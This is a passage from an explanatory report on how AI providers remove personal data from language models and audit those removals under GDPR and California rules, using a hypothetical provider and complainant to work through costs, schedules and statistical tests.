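*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. During the original run, software logs the records used at each step, the random numbers and the size of each adjustment. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the training software's internal state. To remove some records, the provider goes back to the last checkpoint saved before any of them was used and repeats the run from there. The software replaces each removed record with a dummy text that has no effect on the weights, so the repeat run doesn't need the deleted text.

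The largest test used a model with 2.8 billion weights and removed 1,013 of 20,256 records, chosen at random. Every stored value in the replay, including the training software's internal state, matched a separate run that skipped the same records. A smaller model from another family also matched exactly after 400 of 4,000 examples were removed.

"Exact" has a narrow meaning here because both runs kept the original timetable, with gaps where the removed records had been. Ordinary retraining would close those gaps and produce different weights, though neither version would have been trained on the removed records. The two runs also shared much of their code, so an error in it could have affected both.

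The method saves little time when the removed records are scattered. Suppose a run has T positions and m of them, chosen at random, hold records to remove. On average, the first one comes at position (T + 1)/(m + 1), and the provider has to repeat everything from there on. Even with a checkpoint right before it, the expected share of the run to repeat is approximately

m/(m + 1)

Removing one record means repeating half the training run on average, because the record is as likely to appear early in the run as late. Removing 20 records means repeating 95.2% of the run on average, because the replay has to start before the earliest of them. In the test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183.

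| Random records to remove | SISA: share of 100 shards to retrain | Replay: share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 20 | 18% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1,050 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The provider also can't use replay on a model whose training it did not record in this way. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a provider can't add sharding or checkpoints after it has trained and deployed a model, and it considers even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for the largest models. *Unlearning at Scale* tested replay only on short runs that continued the training of finished models on a single graphics processor, and it did not test successive requests. A large chatbot's pretraining uses thousands of processors, and the order in which they combine their results can change the last digits of the weights.

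Both methods work better if the records that people are likely to want removed are close together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting data from groups of people who are likely to request removal into a few small shards, but warn that this could make the model less fair to those groups. With replay, the provider could train on such records last. In one of Abdullah's tests, removing 203 records used late in a training run required repeating only 41% of the run.

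### Risky data in replaceable parts

A provider can go further and keep such data in a part of the model that it can remove or replace. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines modules, called experts, that are each trained separately on one dataset. Removing the news expert made the model worse at news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks. The complete model performed slightly worse than an ordinary model trained on all the data at once, using twice as much computing.

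The example provider could put local news, professional registers and forums into one such module. If retraining the module took a month and cost five million euros (both assumed), the provider could retrain it every month. People would wait a month and a half on average and two months at most, which is within the GDPR's limit. The main model would still have been trained on any pages about them that the sorting had missed.

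*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) isolates data much more finely. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. In every layer, 500 neurons were active for all articles, and each article also activated its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. A detail found in only one article is easier to learn in that article's combination, because updates from other articles disturb those neurons less. Knowledge that many articles share collects in the 500 common neurons. To remove an article, the provider stops using its combination, which requires no retraining.

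The resulting model behaved much like one trained without the article. It lost most facts that appeared only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged related facts about as fast as the targeted ones. The researchers also removed the Harry Potter books from another model, then tried to restore them with further training. A model unlearned with NPO recovered the text in fewer than ten steps, while one unlearned with the researchers' method relearned it no faster than a model that had never seen the books.

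The method's treatment of shared facts could be a problem for Müller. If the newspaper's claim about her appears in the original article and several reprints, the model may store it in the common neurons, and switching off all 12 pages might not remove it. Grouping her pages as one source would avoid this, but the provider has to define the sources before training, when it doesn't know who will ask for removal. Ghosal and colleagues describe handling requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem. They also haven't tested the method on larger models or checked whether the separation survives post-training.

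### Choosing a schedule

The example provider releases an update every two months but trains a new base model only every six months. It could instead retrain the base model for every release, or whenever enough removal requests have accumulated.

| Schedule (all figures assumed) | Average wait in months | Longest wait in months | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base on two fixed dates a year | 7 | 10 | None |
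| New base for every release | 5 | 6 | 400 million euros |
| New base once 3,000 removals are waiting | 5.4 | 6.9 | 220 million euros |
| Fixed dates, plus a module for risky data retrained monthly | 1.5 for data in the module | 2 for data in the module | 60 million euros |

Retraining for every release would shorten the average wait by two months, but it would cost about 32,000 euros per person across 12,600 people a year and still miss the legal deadline. The provider can therefore reasonably call it disproportionate, as long as its filters work.

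If the provider retrains after a set number of removals, each person waits longer when fewer people ask, and an organised campaign could force a run costing 100 million euros. A trigger based on severity makes more sense in principle. If the model keeps revealing where a woman in hiding lives despite the filter, that should count for more than 3,000 outdated job titles. But a new run takes four months, and she can't wait that long. The provider would help her sooner by taking the model offline or going back to an older version that doesn't contain her address.

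The module's figures are the best in the table but have the least evidence behind them, since nobody has published a test of it with real removal requests. The provider decides to try it in a future model. Until then it uses the two fixed dates, because it pays for those runs anyway. In case the product team cancels a run, it also sets a limit of 12 months between freezes, so the longest possible wait would be 16 months.

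On each freeze date, the provider applies the suppression list to the whole corpus, including deletions for people whose statements the current model never produced. At 2,500 a month, these deletions come to about 15,000 in six months. When the new model comes out, the provider restarts its unlearning batch from the new weights, and the batch then covers only the 200 or so people selected since the freeze.

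Fixed dates also let the provider tell people what to expect. In its reply to Müller, the provider can say that it will next freeze its training data on 1 September, expects to release the resulting model on 1 January, and will keep the filter on until then. Retraining may not stop the model from making an invented claim like the one about Holmen, so the provider switches off a filter only if the new model no longer makes the claim.

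### Old versions and descendants

Müller's wait continues past 1 January if the old model stays in use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 but announced no change for developers, who could still build services on them. It gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, again without changing developers' access. If the example provider keeps its old model available for three months after each release, the longest wait grows from 10 months to 13.

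The CNIL expects providers to give their users an updated model and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. It also recommends announcing updates publicly so that people can see how far the provider has met their requests.

A provider can do this only if it knows which other models came from the old one. The example provider therefore keeps a register of each model's base, freeze date and customers.

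| Copy or descendant | Why it may still accuse Müller | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Old version for developers | It has the old weights | Ends access after 90 days |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | The customer's training started from the old weights | Repeats the fine-tuning on the new base |
| The provider's own smaller model | It learned from the old model's answers | Trains a replacement from the new model |
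| Downloaded weights | The provider has no access to them | Publishes the new version and asks users to delete the old one |
| Competitor's model | It may have learned from the chatbot's answers | Notifies the competitor, if it knows of the copying |

Repeating a customer's fine-tuning takes some care, because the customer may have tested its service only with the old version of the model. The provider gives customers the same 90 days to run their own tests.

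The smaller model in the table was made by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Distillation can also undermine retraining, because developers increasingly train new models partly on text that older models wrote. If the old model wrote a practice text about dishonest accountants and named Müller, the claim could enter the new model even though the provider had removed every web page about her from the training data. The provider therefore runs such text through the same filters and suppression list as the web pages.

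A provider cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and anyone who saved them can keep using them on their own computers. A licence can require users to switch to newer versions, but the provider cannot check whether they do.

Outsiders can also distil a model without access to its weights. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If a competitor distilled the example provider's chatbot this way before the filter was in place, its model might repeat the claim about Müller, and she would have to send that company a separate request.

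## Auditing the process and its results

The example provider has told Müller that a filter blocks the claim about fraud, that the provider has deleted her 12 pages, and that the model due on 1 January will not have been trained on them. She can check very little of this by typing her name into the model. An auditor with access to the provider's systems can check more, but needs different evidence for each of the three statements.

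| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider handle the request properly? | Case files, reply times, test requests | Whether the remedy works |
| Has the output stopped? | Repeated questions to every product | Rare answers, untried prompts, and what the weights contain behind a filter |
| Has the data's influence gone? | Training records, repeated training steps, planted pages | Most models, because their developers kept no such records |

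A provider can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may keep a complete file on Müller's request and reply to her on time, while its filter still misses the spelling "Mia Mueller".

### The European review of erasure requests

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. According to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 764 controllers answered their questionnaire, and about 70% of these received fewer than ten requests a year. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". They identified seven recurring faults:

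- no written and up-to-date procedure, which 17 authorities criticised
- little or no staff training
- poor information for people about their right to erasure
- misuse of the exceptions that allow a refusal
- unclear rules on how long to keep data
- no proper method for erasing data from backups
- weak anonymisation in place of deletion

Some controllers could not even say how many requests they had refused.

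Actual practice may be worse than the answers indicate. Fewer than one in ten of the 7,943 controllers the authorities contacted answered, and the EDPB suggests that some stayed silent because they had no procedure or feared an investigation. Only some of the authorities asked for documents to support the answers.

An AI provider can copy some practices of the better organisations. Some use software that automatically records each deletion it makes. Some measure the share of requests they answer within one month, or within three if the deadline is extended, and send the figures to management. Others send their own staff fake requests to check whether they follow the procedure.

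None of the seven faults concerns model weights. The nearest parallel is backups, which many controllers excluded from erasure by default without giving a reason. A provider that did the same with its weights would repeat that mistake. The EDPB also advises controllers to verify that an erasure took place and to be able to demonstrate it. An employee can easily check a customer database by searching for the person again, but nobody can look up Müller in a list of weights. The example provider also receives 72,000 requests a year, far more than most of the organisations surveyed, and the top category in the questionnaire was more than 500.

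### Test requests

The example provider sends itself 50 fake requests a month (an assumed number). They come from employees who have agreed to take part and from invented people. Some arrive through the form and others by email, in several languages. A few are long AI-drafted letters, and a few come from an "impostor" who gets a detail wrong. The reviewers don't know which requests are fake, and an auditor compares each result with the correct one.

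The provider can send fake requests to find failures that leave no case file. If the sorting software discards a genuine request as spam, nobody opens a case, so an auditor who reads only case files will never find it. If the provider sends 300 fake requests in six months and none gets lost, the loss rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 360 lost requests among 36,000 real messages.

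The provider can also test its suppression list with an invented person. It publishes a page about the person on a website it controls, lets its crawler collect the page, and files a removal request. It then moves the page to a new address and checks whether the next crawl brings it back.

### California's audits of data brokers

California will require data brokers that process deletion requests through DROP to undergo an independent audit from 1 January 2028 and every three years after that, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Each broker must keep the audit report for six years and give it to the state privacy agency within five business days of a written request.

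CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a draft from August, describes the work in detail. The auditor would follow a request through the whole system and check whether the broker:

1. chose the deletion lists that fit its data
2. downloaded them at least every 45 days
3. put its own records into the right format
4. hashed them consistently
5. found the correct matches
6. deleted the data, stopped their sale, or applied an exemption correctly
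7. reported the right status
8. kept and used a suppression list
9. passed the instructions on to its contractors

The auditor may check a sample but must test whether the steps produce accurate results. No finding may rest mainly on management's assurances or the existence of a policy. The auditor must not have designed the deletion system or have a financial interest in the broker. For each breach, the report must state what kind of data it affected, how long it lasted and what the broker is doing about it. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the company did not try to influence the findings. Brokers active before 2028 would have to complete their first reports by 1 November 2028.

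These details may change. CalPrivacy opened the formal procedure on 13 November and will hold a public hearing on 6 January 2027, according to its *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026).

Tobin (2026) suggests in *The Fine Print* that auditors compare a sample of the "Record deleted" statuses with what the brokers still hold, and that somebody publish a summary of the results. The statute only requires brokers to give their audit reports to the agency on request. From 2029, according to CalPrivacy, a broker must also disclose at registration whether it has had an audit, but this won't show whether it passed.

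These rules probably don't cover most AI developers, but the draft is a good model for them, mainly because a written policy does not count under the draft as proof that the policy works. The example provider hires an auditor who did not help build its filters or deletion software.

### Testing answers before each release

Before releasing the new model on 1 January, the provider must check whether it still makes the statements people complained about. Its training data exclude the pages of 6,300 people about whom the old weights could produce such statements. The provider asks about each person 149 times, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a statement that appears in 2% of answers. The 6,300 × 149 = 938,700 queries cost about 9,400 euros at one cent each.

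The provider runs these queries with filters and retrieval switched off to see what the weights produce on their own. If the claim about Müller appears even once, her filter stays on. A second run, of another 1,564,500 queries, tests the finished product with retrieval and all filters on. It also covers the 4,200 people who asked too late for this model, because the new model may word an old claim in a way the filter has not been tested on.

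The test has to meet a few conditions:

- It uses the compressed model that users will get, and the second run covers every product, including developer access.
- Some of the prompts are new, and the engineers who built the filters have not seen them. Otherwise they could adjust the filters to the test.
- It includes a harmless question about each person, such as what Müller does for a living, to show whether the filter hides too much.
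- The provider fixes the rules for passing before it sees the results.

2.5 million answers are too many for people to read, so a second model compares each one with the disputed claim. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, reviewers read about 2,500 false alarms, which takes about 21 hours at 30 seconds each. Missed claims are harder to notice. If the second model misses a tenth of them, the chance of detecting a claim that appears in 2% of answers drops from 95% to 93%. The provider can measure how often the model misses claims by adding known examples of them to the answers.

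A model may still produce a claim after a clean result. If the claim appears in 0.5% of answers, there is a 47% chance that none of the 149 tries will produce it. The example provider therefore keeps the filter on after a clean result if a single appearance could put someone in danger.

### A random audit of 300 cases

Software can run the release test for everyone, but a person has to judge whether the reviewer picked the right Mia Müller and whether the reply was truthful. The auditor therefore draws 300 of the 6,300 closed cases at random and examines each from beginning to end, including the identity check, the decision, the date and wording of the reply, the deletion of the pages, and the chatbot's current answers to questions the auditor has written. Assuming two hours per case, the audit takes 600 hours, or a month's work for five people.

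If the auditor finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 3/300, or 1%, so up to 63 of the 6,300 people could still have a case that went wrong. One failure in the sample would raise the limit to 1.6%, or 99 people, and three would raise it to 2.6%, or about 160.

These limits apply only to the kind of case the auditor sampled. A sample of granted requests gives no information about people the provider wrongly refused or turned away at the identity check, so the auditor needs to sample refusals and failed identity checks separately.

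A random sample is also a poor way to check rare, severe cases. Suppose 60 of the 6,300 people would be in danger if the chatbot revealed where they live. A sample of 300 would include about three of them. If the protection had failed for six of the 60, the auditor would have a 25% chance of drawing any of the six, and might report a low overall failure rate while they remained at risk. The auditor therefore examines all 60 cases, which takes another 120 hours.

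Severe cases also shouldn't count the same as others in the final result. If the auditor found ten outdated job titles and one address of a woman in hiding, reporting "11 failures" would conceal the one that matters most. The provider reports severe failures separately and investigates each one as soon as the auditor finds it.

### Why the weights can't prove that data were never used

Even if the new model passes every output test, Müller might still want proof that it was not trained on her pages. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that auditors can verify such a claim only by examining the developer's procedure, as Abdullah X explains. Examining the finished weights is not enough, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

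Suppose a model has a single weight, the average of its training numbers. Training on 2, 4 and 6 gives a weight of 4, and so does training on only 2 and 6. An auditor who sees only the weight cannot tell whether the number 4 was in the training data.

Even in a language model with billions of weights, each training step combines the effects of many texts, so a batch without Müller's article may move the weights in almost the same way as one with it. A second training history that leads to exactly the same weights might be very hard to construct for a real model, but an auditor can't rule one out by looking at the weights.

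### How far membership inference helps

A common form of membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data by comparing the text's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token in that model with its average in a similar model that wasn't trained on it. A lower NLL means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. If the newspaper article about Müller has an average NLL of 2.1 per token in the provider's model and 2.6 in the comparison model, the provider's model may have been trained on it.

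To know how large a difference is suspicious, the auditor needs pages that were certainly not in the training data. The example provider withholds 100,000 randomly chosen pages from its corpus for this purpose, and the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of them. Pages published after the data freeze would be a poor choice because they mention new events, and the model may predict them poorly for that reason alone.

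Suppose the test flags 5% of the pages that the model learned from and 1% of those it didn't. If it flags Müller's article, the odds that the model learned from the article rise fivefold. If it doesn't, the odds fall by only 4% (0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96), since the test probably wouldn't flag the article either way. The provider therefore can't present a negative result to Müller as proof that the model didn't learn from the article.

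The test is more useful for a large group. At 12 pages each, the 6,300 people have 75,600 pages. The auditor would expect about 756 flags if the model had learned from none of them, and 3,780 if the provider had forgotten to apply its suppression list. The auditor would easily notice that difference. But if only 1% of the pages had slipped through, the auditor would expect 786 flags, which is 30 more than if none had, and chance alone often causes a difference that large.

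Copies also complicate the result. If another site quotes half of the article, the model may recognise the text even though the provider deleted the original. Müller would want to know this, but it would not show that the provider lied about deleting the page.

After approximate unlearning, membership inference is a useful check on tests of the model's answers. Abdullah X cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) showing that unlearning text can leave substantial privacy leakage. The provider therefore needs to run both kinds of test for the 50 people a month whose data it tries to unlearn. If membership inference flags their pages more often than the pages withheld from training, their pages probably still influence the model.

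### Planting pages with a known history

The provider can also create test cases with known answers. It writes pages about 200 invented people, with names that no real person seems to have, and adds the pages to the corpus. It then files removal requests for 100 of these people, chosen at random. After training, the auditor asks the model about all 200.

Suppose the model can answer questions about 60 of the 100 people whose pages stayed in the training data and about none of the 100 whose pages were removed. The first group's result shows that the model learns from such pages and that the questions can detect it. Without that comparison, the second group's result might only mean that the pages were too obscure for the model to learn from. Because the provider chose at random whose pages to remove, the difference must come from the removal.

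Planting pages and then requesting their removal tests the whole path from request to finished model, but only for the kinds of pages the provider planted. Müller's data may be in a photo caption or a forum post that the search never found. The planted pages should therefore include misspelled names, reprints and passing mentions. They should not contain accusations, since the chatbot might repeat them about a real person.

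### Logs and hashes as evidence

A model's training history can't be recovered from its weights, so the provider has to record it during training. In a log, the provider can record the hash of the corpus before and after it deletes Müller's pages. It can sign the entry with a secret key so that others can confirm who made it. If every entry also contains the hash of the one before it, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. The provider sends the latest hash to the auditor each week, so it can't secretly rewrite the whole log either.

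The auditor then knows that the provider made a certain statement at a certain time and has not changed it since. The statement may still be false, for example if the software logged a deletion that failed. To check it, the auditor searches the stored corpus for a sample of the deleted pages. If the corpus has an index of page hashes in numerical order, the auditor can quickly see that the hash of Müller's article is missing. The auditor has to search separately for near-duplicates because their hashes differ from the original's.

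Connecting the cleaned corpus with the finished weights is harder. An auditor can do this with the replay records that Abdullah X describes, which take up only 32 bytes per small training step, plus a list of the examples used. If a replay on the same software and hardware gives identical weights, the recorded procedure and data produced them. The auditor must then compare their hash with that of the model in use, because the provider could have tested one model and deployed another.

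The example provider can't repeat a run that costs 100 million euros just for an audit. If it can make its training repeatable at that scale, which nobody has yet shown, the auditor can choose ten of 1,000 sections at random and repeat those for about a million euros. If the provider had secretly left in all 75,600 pages, each section would contain about 76 of them, so repeating even one section would reveal the deception. If it had left in only Müller's 12, the auditor would have about an 11% chance of choosing a section that contains any of them. Repeating sections is therefore a good check against a general failure or deception, but it can't guarantee that any one person's pages were removed.

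### Keeping proof while deleting identifiers

To prove that it handled Müller's request, the provider wants to keep her name, the accusation, the test results and the list of deleted pages. Together, these records would form a more organized collection of data about her than any the corpus contained. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, but it also forbids them from keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

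The Californian draft contains the same conflict. A broker's suppression list must include hashed identifiers even for people the broker held no data about. CalPrivacy would forbid brokers to use the list for anything other than suppression. The draft also seems to let a company that stops being a broker keep the identifiers until its last audit is over.

Replay records raise the same problem. In Abdullah X's system, the training plan may keep a deleted record's identifier to mark the empty place. This is harmless if the identifier is a random number. If it is a web address ending in "mia-mueller-fraud-conviction", the log still contains the accusation. An ordinary hash of the address would not help much, because people could guess the address and check whether its hash matches.

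The example provider splits the evidence into separate parts, with assumed storage periods:

| Record | What it contains | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Random case number, dates, remedy, test totals, hashes of the corpus | Ten years |
| Case file | Name, contact details, claim, evidence, reply | Three years after the last reply |
| Suppression list | Name, context words, addresses and MinHash numbers of deleted pages | Until the person withdraws |
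| Test answers | Full text of failures; only totals for the rest | Until the provider fixes the failure and the next audit ends |

The organization handling the requests encrypts each case file with a separate key and destroys the key after three years, which also makes copies in old backups unreadable. After that, the audit log still shows that case 48213 led to the deletion of 12 pages, but not whose they were.

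This leaves the provider with less proof. If Müller complains in year five, the provider can't find her log entry by name. It therefore sends her a signed receipt with the case number when it closes the case. She can use the receipt to show which entry is hers, and nobody else can link her to it once the provider has destroyed its copy. If she loses the receipt, the provider can still test its current model for her claim, but may no longer be able to show what it did five years earlier.

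### What the provider should publish

Outsiders can't inspect case files or training logs, so they depend on published figures. Data brokers in California already have to report the median and mean number of days they take to respond, according to CalPrivacy. They also have to report the number of requests they deny and the legal provision they rely on, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The example provider publishes a similar table every month, with more detail on remedies.

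| Measure | One month (all figures assumed) |
|---|---|
| Requests received | 6,000 |
| Stopped before a decision | 284 failed the identity check; 716 stayed incomplete |
| Statement not reproduced | 1,500 |
| Granted | 1,750 |
| Refused, by reason | 1,040 professional matters; 380 political activities; 210 crime; 100 claims not shown to be false; 20 other |
| Time to reply | Median 12 days; slowest 61 days; 3% took more than a month |
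| Still open at the end of the month | 2,600; the oldest had waited 47 days |
| Remedy used (often several per person) | 1,750 output blocks; 700 page exclusions; 2,500 deletions from the corpus; 50 attempts at unlearning |
| Recurrences | 40 found by the provider's tests; 9 reported by the people concerned |
| Appeals | 175 filed; 30 successful |

The provider should publish counts as well as percentages. It granted 29% of the requests it received, 35% of those it verified, and 50% of those in which it reproduced the statement. All three percentages are correct, but the provider has an incentive to report only the highest.

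The median reply time can also mislead. It could be 12 days even if 40% of people waited longer than the law allows, so the report needs to include the slowest reply time and the share of late replies. Both times cover only answered requests, so the provider could make them look better by leaving difficult cases open. The number and age of open requests would show this.

A provider may find few recurrences only because it seldom looks for them, so it should publish how many people and prompts it tested, and which products. If recurrences rose from 40 to 80 after the provider doubled its tests, that would be no cause for alarm, but a rise in reports from the people concerned probably would be.

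An auditor should compare the published totals with the logs every year. California's rules for data brokers are strict about such figures, and CalPrivacy warns that an honest mistake in a broker's registration counts the same as a deliberate falsehood. No comparable rule seems to cover AI companies' figures on removal requests, so the example provider has its auditor sign the table.

The table can reveal who made a request if a category is very small. For example, if it listed a single refused request about a mayor's bribery conviction in the month before an election, local readers would know who had asked. The provider therefore merges any category with fewer than ten people into a larger one.
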